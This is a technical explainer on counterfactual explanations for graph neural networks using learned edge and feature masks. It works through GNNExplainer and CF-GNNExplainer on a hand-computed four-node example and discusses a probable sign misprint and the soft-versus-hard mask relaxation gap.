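# Counterfactual explanations for graph neural networks by learned masks on edges and node features

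## Graph neural networks, counterfactuals and masks

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Typical tasks are predicting whether a molecule is toxic or which topic a paper in a citation network belongs to. A counterfactual explanation of such a prediction is a changed version of the input, ideally changed as little as possible, for which the trained network gives a different prediction.

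One family of methods searches for that version with a mask, an array of adjustable numbers that multiply the graph's edges or its nodes' features. Gradient descent adjusts the mask through repeated small corrections, the same way it trains neural networks. The weights of the explained model, the network whose prediction needs explaining, stay fixed. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu et al., 2023) classes such methods as post-hoc because they explain a finished model without changing its design or training.

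### A graph as two matrices

Cora, a citation network on which researchers often test GNNs, contains 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links between them. A GNN receives this data as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a link joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and 1,433 columns, which record the words that occur in it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) ignored the direction of the citations, so their $A$ is symmetric.

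A molecule fits the same format, with atoms as nodes, bonds as edges and the chemical element of each atom in $X$. The data are then many small graphs instead of one large one. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) used 4,337 molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on a bacterium, and called the dataset MUTAG. That name is ambiguous, because *GNNX-Bench* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) calls a dataset of that size Mutagenicity and uses MUTAG only for a set of 188 molecules.

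### Message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. Each node $v$ starts with its feature vector as its state $h_v^0$. In every round $t$ it collects a message from each neighbour $w$, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with its own state:

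$$h_v^{t+1}=U_t\Big(h_v^t,\;\sum_{w\in N(v)} M_t\big(h_w^t,\,h_v^t,\,e_{vw}\big)\Big).$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge, such as the type of a bond. Training determines the message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$. The adjacency matrix enters only through $N(v)$, which specifies the nodes that send messages to $v$.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a particularly simple case, and many explanation methods use it as their standard explained model. One layer turns the matrix $H^{(l)}$ of all node states into the next one:

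$$H^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I,\quad H^{(0)}=X.$$

$W^{(l)}$ contains the trained weights of the layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that the update includes the node's own state as well as those of its neighbours. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, the number of edges at each node including the self-loop. The formula multiplies the message from $w$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_w}$, where $\tilde d_v$ and $\tilde d_w$ are the degrees of the two nodes. Without this normalisation, a paper with hundreds of citations would accumulate far larger sums than a paper with two. Kipf and Welling chose this exact form partly because an earlier version, which added the self-loops after normalising,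 could make values explode or vanish over several layers.

A classifier for Cora stacks two such layers. The second layer uses a softmax function instead of ReLU to turn scores into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

With degree normalisation, deleting an edge also changes the weights of messages along other edges at its endpoints. Suppose a node $v$ has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, that have no other links. Counting self-loops, $v$ has degree 3 and $a$ has degree 2, so the message from $a$ to $v$ has weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. Deleting the edge between $v$ and $b$ removes the message from $b$ and lowers the degree of $v$ to 2, which raises the weight of the message from $a$ to 0.5.

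The formula also accepts entries of $A$ other than 0 and 1. An edge of weight 0.5 transmits a weakened message, and the output of the network varies smoothly with that weight. A citation in Cora is either present or absent, and the explained model was not trained on fractional edges, but its output can still be computed for them. Learned masks depend on these fractional weights, which also cause several of their difficulties.

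### What a prediction depends on

After one layer, the state of a node depends on the node and its direct neighbours. In the next layer those neighbours transmit states that already contain information from their own neighbours, and so the reach grows by one step per layer. A GNN with $l$ layers computes the state of a node from the nodes and edges at most $l$ steps away, its computation neighbourhood. Ying and colleagues call it the computation graph, and Kosan and colleagues the inference subgraph. For a two-layer GCN on Cora it contains the paper, the papers with a link to it, and the papers with a link to those. An explanation of this one prediction can ignore everything else. (Strictly, the degree of a node on the rim counts its links to nodes outside, which gives those links a faint influence through the normalisation. Definitions of the neighbourhood usually disregard this.)

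The discussion so far concerns node classification, where each node has its own label. In graph classification, the whole graph has one label, such as "toxic" for a molecule. Here the network adds a readout, a function that merges the final states of all nodes into one vector. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the plain sum as an example. Since every node feeds into the readout, an edit anywhere in the graph can change the prediction. Ying and colleagues point out that explanations for a single node tend to be small connected subgraphs, because an edge with no path to that node cannot influence its prediction. This reasoning does not apply when a readout pools the whole graph, so the explanation may consist of separate pieces.

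### The counterfactual problem

Counterfactual explanations for graphs come from earlier work on explaining decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. This explanation requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. It describes a nearby "possible world" in which the decision is different, and the applicant can use it to understand or contest the refusal, or to plan the next application.

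For a graph, the corresponding statement names edits to $A$ and $X$. De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, give the example of a molecule that a model predicts to be mutagenic: the counterfactual is a second molecule, as close as possible to the original in bonds and atom features, that the model predicts to be harmless. If $f$ is the explained model and $d$ a measure of distance between graphs, the task is

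$$\min_{A',X'}\; d\big((A,X),(A',X')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(A',X')\neq f(A,X).$$

Kosan and colleagues define the problem this way and note that $d$ is usually the number of edges added or deleted, with the nodes held fixed. For an undirected graph, that number is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of $A$ and $A'$, because each edge appears twice in the matrix. A user who wants a particular class can require that class instead of accepting any different one.

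The problem may have no solution. For instance, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* that if a method can only delete edges, sometimes no set of deletions changes the prediction. Papers therefore report both validity (the share of cases in which a method finds an input that changes the prediction) and explanation size (the number of edits).

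Even where a solution exists, finding the smallest one by trial takes a lot of computation. A neighbourhood with 30 edges has $2^{30}$ possible sets of deletions, more than a billion. Gradient descent would need less, but it cannot work on the condition directly, because the predicted class stays constant until it jumps and so provides no useful gradient to show which edits bring the jump closer.

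Wachter and colleagues got round this by moving the condition into the objective. For a model with a numerical output and a target value $y'$, they solve

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

In practice they minimise for a given $\lambda$, check how far the output still is from the target, raise $\lambda$ and repeat until it is close enough. Work on graphs generally attaches the weight to the other term. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, follow Wachter and colleagues with a loss of the form

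$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ pushes the prediction away from the original class, $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}$ counts the edits, and $\beta$ sets the price of an edit. For a given $\lambda$ the two forms express the same trade-off, with $\beta=1/\lambda$. The difference lies in the procedure: raising $\lambda$ step by step keeps up the pressure until the prediction gives way, whereas a fixed $\beta$ may be too high from the start.

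Suppose a prediction changes only after two particular deletions, which together lower the prediction loss by 0.7. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for the deletions is 0.2, so making them lowers the total loss. At $\beta=0.5$ the penalty is 1.0, and the unedited graph has the lower total loss. The minimum of a penalised objective may therefore not be a counterfactual. Prado-Romero and colleagues raise this objection to the loss in CF-GNNExplainer, which, as they rewrite it, allows the unchanged input as a solution. They contrast it with a method for molecules that considers only candidates that already change the prediction. The penalised form can be optimised with gradients but doesn't guarantee a counterfactual, so a method that uses it has to test each candidate on the explained model.

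### Factual explanations

The older and larger part of the literature deals with factual explanations, which are parts of the input that suffice to keep the original prediction. Kosan and colleagues formulate the task as finding the subgraph with the fewest edges for which the explained model still predicts the same class. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference between conventional and counterfactual explanations with a rejected credit card application. A conventional explanation might be that the applicant's credit score was too low, while a counterfactual one would consist of the smallest changes, for example in the applicant's transactions, that lead to approval.

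Deleting the subgraph that a factual explanation picks out does not always produce a counterfactual, because the rest of the graph may contain a second pattern that supports the same class. If a molecule has two chemical groups and either is enough for the prediction "mutagenic", one group is a complete factual explanation, but the prediction changes only if both are removed. Even when deleting the subgraph does change the prediction, it may remove far more than necessary. Lucic and colleagues therefore describe factual and counterfactual methods as solving "fundamentally different problems", although the methods share most of their techniques, especially the mask.

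### Where masks came from

Learned masks were used on images before they were used on graphs. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) gave every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that controlled how much the method erased it, and trained these numbers by gradient descent while keeping the image classifier fixed. In their "deletion game", the mask erases the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, and in the opposite "preservation game", it keeps the smallest region that maintains the score. Erased pixels have to be replaced with something, and Fong and Vedaldi compared a constant colour, random noise and blur. An edge is easier to erase because a zero in the adjacency matrix already means there is no edge.

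GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published in 2019, brought the preservation game to graphs. Seven years later Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, still count it among the most popular explainers. Its starting point is information theory. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph $G_S$, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

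$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model being explained is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task reduces to finding a small subgraph on which the model's prediction is as certain as possible.

A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so Ying and colleagues assume that each edge stays in the graph independently, with its own probability. Instead of averaging the model's uncertainty over many sampled graphs, they run the model once on the average graph, whose edges carry those probabilities as weights. This step would be mathematically justified if the model were convex, but they concede that neural networks are not. They defend it empirically, reporting that with suitable penalties the search tended to end in good explanations.

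The version they actually optimise is short. Let $M$ be a matrix of freely adjustable numbers, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplication cell by cell. For the predicted class $y$ and the computation neighbourhood with matrices $A_c$ and $X_c$, GNNExplainer minimises

$$-\log P\big(y \mid A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X_c\big).$$

The array $\sigma(M)$ is a soft mask, in which an edge with a value near 1 transmits its messages almost in full and an edge with a value near 0 transmits almost nothing. Optimizing this objective alone does little to shrink the mask. Ying and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the sum of the mask values, which favours small explanations, and an entropy penalty, which drives each value towards 0 or 1. Finally, they discard the edges with low values, leaving a hard mask, which is a definite list of edges.

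Features have their own mask, $F$, with one entry for each column of $X$, shared by all nodes in the explanation. GNNExplainer removes a feature by replacing it with random values $Z$ drawn from the data rather than with zero, because zero may itself be informative. The model receives $Z+(X_S-Z)\odot F$, where an entry of 1 in $F$ keeps the true value and an entry of 0 substitutes the random one.

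To test the method, Ying and colleagues built graphs with planted patterns, such as house shapes attached to a random network, and trained GNNs to recognise the role of each node. They then checked whether the highest mask values fell on the edges of the pattern. GNNExplainer beat two alternatives, based on gradients and attention weights, by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on the hardest dataset. On the molecules it highlighted carbon rings and the groups NO₂ and NH₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. The synthetic result depends on the researchers having set the explanation's size limit to the true size of the pattern, which a user would not know. It also depends on the assumption that the trained GNN relies on the whole pattern.

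### Reversing the aim

Ying and colleagues already used the phrase "counterfactual explanation" in passing, for a node or edge whose removal sharply lowers the probability of the prediction. Their objective nevertheless rewards a mask for keeping that probability high. Turning the method into a search for counterfactuals takes two changes of direction, which are easiest to see in simplified objectives for an edge mask:

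$$\text{factual:}\quad -\log P\big(y\mid A_c\odot\sigma(M),X_c\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{edges}}\sigma(M),$$

$$\text{counterfactual:}\quad \log P\big(y\mid A_c\odot\sigma(M),X_c\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{edges}}\big(1-\sigma(M)\big).$$

For a counterfactual mask, the prediction term changes sign, so training pushes the mask to make the original class $y$ less probable. The penalty now applies to the edges the mask removes instead of those it keeps. A counterfactual mask should therefore leave nearly all edges in place, whereas a factual mask becomes useful when it reduces the graph to a few edges. The reversal also removes the need for a size limit. Lucic and colleagues stress that earlier explainers required the user to choose in advance how many edges to keep, whereas the size of a counterfactual depends on how many edits it takes to change the class.

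Soft weights cause more trouble in counterfactual masks than in factual ones. A factual mask that is slightly off still highlights roughly the right region of the graph. A counterfactual has to change the prediction, and a soft mask can do so by slightly weakening twenty edges without removing any of them. Wachter and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem with a network that predicted law students' grades. Their data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They solved it by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, then keeping the result closer to the original input. This takes two runs for one binary variable, but would take more than a billion for the 30 edges of a modest neighbourhood, so graph methods need another way to turn soft weights into definite edits.

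Edge masks also cannot add edges, since the formula gives no edge where $A_c$ has a zero, whatever the mask value. Villia and colleagues trace this restriction to the factual explainers whose masks the early counterfactual methods borrowed, and argue that it makes counterfactuals less informative. CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic and colleagues, 2022) searches only for edge deletions.

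## Learning a mask over the edges, step by step

CF-GNNExplainer, which Lucic and colleagues presented at AISTATS 2022, explains one node's prediction at a time. It starts with a mask that keeps every edge in the node's computation neighbourhood. In each of up to 500 rounds, it converts the mask into a definite set of edges, runs the explained model on the resulting graph, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent. It returns whichever of these graphs changed the prediction with the fewest deleted edges.

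A graph with four nodes is enough to follow the method by hand. The target node $t$ has the feature −1. Its neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the features 2, 1 and −1 and no other links. The explained model is a one-layer GCN whose only weight is 1, and a positive score for $t$ means class 1, while any other score means class 0. Counting self-loops, $t$ has degree 4 and each neighbour has degree 2, so the score is

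$$s=\frac{-1}{4}+\frac{2+1-1}{\sqrt{4\cdot 2}}\approx 0.457,$$

and the model predicts class 1. With three edges it is easy to try each deletion. Without $a$, the score falls to −0.333 and the prediction changes to class 0. Without $b$ it is 0.075, and without $c$ it rises to 0.891. The smallest counterfactual is therefore the deletion of the edge between $t$ and $a$. CF-GNNExplainer has to find it from gradients, without going through the combinations.

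### A mask from network compression

The mask comes from work on making neural networks smaller. Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu (2016), in *Training Sparse Neural Networks*, wanted to remove most of the weights of an image classifier without losing accuracy. They multiplied each weight matrix, cell by cell, by a matrix of gates, so that a gate of 0 removes its weight. Because a gate that is either 0 or 1 cannot change gradually, they trained a real number between 0 and 1 for each gate and rounded it at 0.5 whenever the network computed an output. They also tried drawing each gate at random, with the real number as the probability of a 1. Accuracy was very similar, and they preferred rounding because it always gives the same network.

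Rounding makes training difficult because a tiny change in the real number usually leaves the rounded gate unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Srinivas and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward computation but treats the rounding as the identity when it computes gradients. They added two penalties for each gate value $g$. One is proportional to $g(1-g)$, which is largest at 0.5 and so drives gates towards 0 or 1. The other is proportional to $g$ and penalises every gate that stays open. On LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, this method cut the weights from 431,000 to about 18,000, while accuracy went from 99.20% to 99.19%.

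In CF-GNNExplainer, Lucic and colleagues moved the gates from the weights to the adjacency matrix. Srinivas and colleagues trained weights and gates together on a whole dataset, whereas CF-GNNExplainer keeps the weights fixed and trains a new set of gates for each node. A good counterfactual removes very few edges, so the penalty now applies to closed gates instead of open ones. The new loss omits the $g(1-g)$ penalty, so no term specifically pushes a gate towards 0 or 1.

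### From adjustable numbers to a candidate graph

The adjustable numbers form a matrix $M$ with a row and a column for every node in the neighbourhood, and each cell starts at 1. Three operations turn $M$ into a candidate graph:

$$S=\sigma(M),\qquad B_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_{ij}\geq 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } S_{ij}<0.5,\end{cases}\qquad \bar A=B\odot A_c.$$

$S$ is the soft mask, $B$ is the hard mask, and $\bar A$ is the adjacency matrix of the candidate graph. This graph omits every edge whose entry in $B$ is 0. (Lucic and colleagues write $\hat P$ for $M$ and $P$ for $B$.)

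The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so an edge remains in the candidate graph as long as its number in $M$ is not negative. Each number starts at 1 and has to fall below 0 before its edge is deleted. Lucic and colleagues describe $M$ as having entries between 0 and 1, which cannot be literally right, because the sigmoid of such an entry lies between 0.5 and about 0.73 and the method would never delete an edge. In their random baseline, they draw the entries of the same matrix from −1 to 1, so there they do apply the threshold to negative numbers. They do not specify what happens at exactly 0.5, but Lučić (2022) keeps the edge in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on CF-GNNExplainer.

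Lucic and colleagues train one number for the two cells of an undirected edge. They adjust a vector and copy its entries into both halves of $M$. The four-node graph shows why separate numbers would cause trouble. For the edge between $t$ and $a$, the cell in the row of $t$ controls the message from $a$ to $t$, and the score rises with it at a rate of 0.681. The cell in the row of $a$ affects the score only through the degree of $a$. A higher degree weakens the message, so the score changes with this cell at a rate of −0.177. Gradient descent on two separate numbers would therefore weaken the edge in one direction and strengthen it in the other. With a shared number, the rate is the sum of the two, 0.504.

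The masked network is the explained model with the hard mask inserted. For a one-layer GCN it is

$$g(A_c,X_c;B)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\bar D^{-1/2}\,(B\odot A_c+I)\,\bar D^{-1/2}X_cW\right).$$

The weights $W$ are those of the explained model.

The degree matrix $\bar D$ contains the degrees after the deletions. If the method kept the old degrees, the score without $a$ would be −0.25 instead of −0.333, and the score without $b$ would be 0.104 instead of 0.075. Neither error changes the class in this example. With a score closer to zero, however, the masked network's predicted class could flip when the explained model's would not.

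The mask multiplies $A_c$ before the identity matrix is added, so it never changes the self-loops. Lucic and colleagues want a node's update to always include its own previous state. Deleting a self-loop would also not be a meaningful edit, because the GCN adds self-loops to whatever graph it receives. The self-loops keep every degree at 1 or more, so the normalisation never divides by zero. When all three edges are deleted, $t$ has only its own feature left and its score is −1.

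The one-layer formula is only an illustration. In their experiments, Lucic and colleagues explain a GCN with three layers. The same mask has to apply in every layer, because deleting an edge removes it from the graph, not just from a single round of messages. The method also works with other types of GNN, provided that gradients can pass from the prediction back to the edges. The user therefore needs access to the model's internals. Lucic and colleagues accept this restriction because, they argue, people in many practical situations have full access to the model they want to explain.

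### The loss

Written out for an original class $y$, the loss of CF-GNNExplainer is

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb 1\big[f(\bar A,X_c)=y\big]\cdot\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}=-\log P(y).$$

$P(y)$ is the probability that the masked network assigns to the original class. Its negative logarithm is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which classifiers are commonly trained to minimise because it is small when the correct class has a high probability. Here the NLL has a minus sign in front, so lowering $\mathcal L$ makes the original class less probable. In the example, the sigmoid of the score gives the probability of class 1, which is 0.612 at the start, so the NLL is 0.490.

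The distance term $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}$ counts the deleted edges through the absolute differences between $A_c$ and $\bar A$.

The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 while the explained model still predicts the original class for the candidate graph, and 0 once the prediction has changed. Without it, the prediction term could keep driving deletions that are no longer needed, because the NLL has no upper limit. The four-node graph has eight possible sets of deletions, including the empty one. With $\beta=0.1$ and no indicator, deleting both $a$ and $b$ would give the lowest loss, although deleting $a$ alone is enough to change the prediction.

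The indicator prevents this but has an awkward side effect, which appears when one works out the loss for the original graph and for each single deletion:

| Graph | Score of $t$ | Class | Loss at $\beta=0.1$ | Loss at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.457 | 1 | −0.490 | −0.490 |
| Without $a$ | −0.333 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Without $b$ | 0.075 | 1 | −0.556 | −0.156 |
| Without $c$ | 0.891 | 1 | −0.244 | 0.156 |

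The only counterfactual in the table has the highest loss in both columns. Every counterfactual has a positive loss, because its prediction term is zero and each deletion adds $\beta$. The unedited graph has a distance term of zero and a prediction term of at most zero, so its loss cannot be positive. This graph, which Prado-Romero and colleagues criticised as a permitted solution, therefore has a lower loss than every counterfactual. Lucic and colleagues define the optimal counterfactual as the one that minimises the loss, but with this prediction term the minimum is never a counterfactual.

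CF-GNNExplainer can still find counterfactuals because it uses only the slope of the loss, which points towards a less certain prediction until the prediction flips. It doesn't use the loss to compare finished graphs. Among the counterfactuals it finds, it chooses the one with the fewest deletions.

### One step of descent

To obtain a slope, one has to let the edge weights vary continuously. Let $p_i$ be the weight of the edge between $t$ and neighbour $i$, and $x_i$ the neighbour's feature. The degree of $t$ is then $d=1+p_a+p_b+p_c$, the degree of neighbour $i$ is $1+p_i$, and the score becomes

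$$s=-\frac1d+\sum_i\frac{x_i\,p_i}{\sqrt{d\,(1+p_i)}}.$$

Its derivative with respect to one edge weight has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_i}=\frac{1}{d^2}-\frac{1}{2d^{3/2}}\sum_j\frac{x_j\,p_j}{\sqrt{1+p_j}}+\frac{x_i}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{2+p_i}{2(1+p_i)^{3/2}}.$$

The first two parts describe how the degree of $t$ affects its self-loop and its incoming messages, and they are the same for all three edges. The third describes the message from neighbour $i$. In the original graph, where all edge weights are 1, the sum is $0.0625-0.0884+0.2652\,x_i$, which is about 0.504 for $a$, 0.239 for $b$ and −0.291 for $c$.

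Extending these slopes linearly to a full deletion gives predicted scores of −0.047 without $a$, 0.218 without $b$ and 0.748 without $c$. The true values are −0.333, 0.075 and 0.891. The slopes have the right signs and rank the edges correctly, but the predicted size of each effect is wrong, and the predicted score without $a$ is only just low enough for a flip.

The slope of the loss with respect to $M_a$ follows from the chain rule. Suppose the method computes the prediction with the hard mask and uses the straight-through estimator for the threshold. Then

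$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial M_a}=\underbrace{(1-0.612)}_{\text{log-probability}}\times\underbrace{0.504}_{\text{score}}\times\underbrace{0.197}_{\text{sigmoid at }1}\approx 0.0384.$$

The same calculation gives 0.0182 for $b$ and −0.0222 for $c$. The distance term adds nothing at this point because no edge is missing yet, and automatic differentiation software normally assigns the absolute value a slope of 0 at 0.

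Gradient descent subtracts the slope multiplied by the learning rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value that Lucic and colleagues report as best, the first step is

$$M_a:\;1\to 0.9962,\qquad M_b:\;1\to 0.9982,\qquad M_c:\;1\to 1.0022.$$

All three numbers are still far above 0, so the candidate graph is unchanged and the next step is almost identical. Only the slope of the sigmoid changes, growing slightly as $M_a$ gets closer to 0. After 223 steps, $M_a$ drops below 0, while $M_b$ has reached about 0.56 and $M_c$ about 1.44. The candidate graph no longer has the edge to $a$, and the explained model predicts class 0.

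The learning rate and the number of iterations can therefore determine whether the search finds an explanation. Lucic and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with limits of 100, 300 and 500 iterations. In the example, a rate of 1 flips the prediction after 23 steps. A rate of 0.01 would need more than 2,200 steps, so the search would reach any of these limits without finding an explanation. At a rate of 0.1, the search would also fail with the limit of 100.

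### The plus sign in the printed update

Lucic and colleagues write the update as $M\leftarrow M+\alpha\nabla\mathcal L$, and Lučić repeats the plus sign in the thesis. The sign should be a minus, since the method is supposed to minimise the loss.

Followed literally, the printed rule would raise $M_a$ and lower $M_c$. After 386 steps, the candidate graph would lose the edge to $c$ and the score would rise to 0.891, making class 1 more certain. The distance term would then keep $M_c$ low, because maximizing this term adds deletions. Dropping the minus sign in front of the NLL would correct the direction of the prediction term, but the distance term would still favour deletions.

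The plus is almost certainly a misprint. Lucic and colleagues report getting their best results with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose standard form subtracts the gradient. De Sanctis and colleagues, whose method XPlore extends CF-GNNExplainer, print the corresponding update with a minus sign.

### Soft or hard mask in the loss

It is harder to tell which mask enters the loss. Lucic and colleagues define the masked network $g$ with the hard mask, but they take the gradient with respect to $M$. The threshold between the two has zero slope almost everywhere, so the equations as printed provide no direction for the search. An implementation has to either use the straight-through estimator, as in the calculation above, or compute the loss with the soft mask.

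The notation is some evidence for the soft mask. In the prediction term, Lucic and colleagues use the explained model $f$ for the indicator and the masked network $g$ for the NLL. With a hard mask, the two would give the same output for the candidate graph, so there would be little reason to distinguish them. However, Lucic and colleagues took the mask from Srinivas and colleagues, who rounded their gates in the forward computation. De Sanctis and colleagues likewise apply the threshold in XPlore before evaluating the loss. The README for Lucic and colleagues' code covers commands and settings, and does not show which mask they used.

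The choice has consequences even on four nodes. A soft mask starts at $\sigma(1)\approx 0.731$ for every edge, so the search begins on a weakened graph on which $t$ has a score of 0.309 instead of 0.457. (Srinivas and colleagues found that clipping their gates to the range from 0 to 1 worked better than a sigmoid. With clipping, a starting value of 1 would have left the edges at full strength.)

If the distance term also uses the soft mask, it counts each edge as 0.269 of a deletion at the start, and its gradient pushes every soft weight towards 1 with magnitude $\beta$. The prediction term's gradient pushes the weight of $a$ down with magnitude 0.284. At $\beta=0.5$ the distance term is stronger, so all three weights rise towards 1 and the search never deletes an edge. At $\beta=0.1$ the prediction term is stronger for $a$ and $b$, and the first step lowers both weights.

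An implementation could also use the soft mask for the prediction and the hard mask for the distance, without a straight-through estimator. The number of deleted edges then changes only when an edge crosses the threshold, so the distance term has no gradient and $\beta$ has no influence on the search. Once the prediction flips, the indicator switches off the prediction term too, and only momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, could still move the mask. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to choose between these versions, and the published value of $\beta$ does not have the same effect in each.

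### Recording the best counterfactual

CF-GNNExplainer tests the hard mask, whichever mask the loss uses. In every iteration, it runs the explained model on the candidate graph $\bar A$ and compares the predicted class with the original. It records the first graph that gets a different class, and replaces it with any later counterfactual that has no more deletions. If several counterfactuals tie for the fewest deletions, the method therefore returns the last one it found. The explanation is the difference between the original graph and the recorded one. In the example, this is the single edge between $t$ and $a$, without which the model would have predicted class 0.

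The record guarantees that any explanation the method returns is a counterfactual made of whole edges and confirmed by the explained model. It also preserves that counterfactual if the search later moves away from it. In the version of the example with the hard mask and $\beta=0.5$, the indicator switches off the prediction term when the edge to $a$ disappears, leaving only the distance term. The next step raises $M_a$ by $0.1\times0.5\times0.25=0.0125$, which is enough to bring the edge back. The search may then move back and forth across the boundary, but the graph without $a$ stays in the record.

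The method has no comparable guarantee that the explanation is the smallest possible. It returns the smallest counterfactual among at most 500 candidates, many of which can be the same graph, so it may miss a smaller one. In the example, the first 223 candidates are all identical to the original graph. An empty record can mean that no set of deletions changes the prediction, or only that the steps were too short for any number in $M$ to reach 0.

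### Settings and cost

Lucic and colleagues chose their settings by the number of counterfactuals each produced. On all three of their synthetic datasets, they report the best results with SGD, 500 iterations, $\beta=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1. They used no momentum on the two tree-based datasets and a momentum of 0.9 on BA-Shapes, where house-shaped patterns are attached to a denser random network.

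The README gives a learning rate of 0.01 for BA-Shapes, where the paper gives 0.1, but the two agree on the other two datasets. The tenfold difference matters because the method deletes an edge only once its mask parameter has fallen from 1 to 0. When successive gradients point the same way, a momentum of 0.9 makes the steps up to ten times as long. In that case, the README's setting comes close to a rate of 0.1 without momentum, and the paper's to a rate of 1.

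Generating one explanation takes $O(KN^2)$ time, where $K$ is the number of iterations and $N$ the number of nodes in the computation neighbourhood. The $N^2$ term arises because each iteration applies the mask to an $N\times N$ matrix, recomputes the degrees from it and passes messages through it. The formula treats the numbers of features and layers as constants, although both add to the running time in practice.

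The matrix grows with the square of the number of nodes, so its size depends heavily on the graph. In Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with rings of six nodes attached, an average neighbourhood has about 19 nodes, so the matrix has 361 cells. In BA-Shapes the average is about 304 nodes, which makes 92,416 cells, or roughly 46 million cell updates over 500 iterations. Most of those updates are to empty cells, since such a neighbourhood contains only about 1,100 edges. A mask that can only delete edges doesn't need the empty cells, so an implementation that stored one number per edge would avoid much of this computation.

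The search also starts from scratch for every node. Lucic and colleagues' experiments took about 375 hours in total on a single graphics processor. They note that methods for explaining individual predictions commonly require a lot of computation, and that users typically want explanations for only part of a dataset.

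## Soft masks and direct selection of edges

Many mask methods train on a graph with fractional edge weights and turn those weights into definite edits only after training. They do this because enumerating all subsets of edges in a large graph is infeasible, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes. A soft mask must still be converted into a list of whole edges to serve as an explanation, because an edge of weight 0.5 does not exist in the data. Deleting the listed edges may not have the effect that the fractional weights had.

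### The relaxation gap

In the four-node graph, the target $t$ has a score of 0.457 and the model predicts class 1. Suppose that training ends with a weight of 0.51 on the edges to $a$ and $b$ and a weight of 1 on the edge to $c$. The degree of $t$ is then 3.02, and its score is

$$s=-\frac{1}{3.02}+\frac{0.51\cdot(2+1)}{\sqrt{3.02\cdot 1.51}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{3.02\cdot 2}}\approx-0.022.$$

The soft mask changes the prediction to class 0, but thresholding it at 0.5 keeps all three edges. This restores the original graph, which has a score of 0.457 and is predicted as class 1. The relaxation gap is the difference between the model's output under a soft mask and its output under the hard mask derived from it. Here it is 0.479 in the score, or about 0.12 in the probability of class 1.

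The gap can also make a method miss a counterfactual. With a weight of 0.49 on the edge to $a$ and 1 on the other two, the soft score is 0.143, so the model still predicts class 1. Thresholding deletes the edge to $a$, and the score falls to −0.333. A method that checked only the soft prediction would discard this mask, although thresholding it gives the smallest counterfactual.

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines the conversion for any threshold between 0 and 1, and different thresholds can produce different explanations from the same mask. With the weights (0.51, 0.51, 1), every threshold up to 0.51 keeps the whole graph, and every higher one deletes both $a$ and $b$. Deleting both flips the prediction, but one deletion would be enough, and no threshold deletes $a$ alone. More generally, varying the threshold on a mask over $m$ edges yields at most $m+1$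 of the $2^m$ possible graphs.

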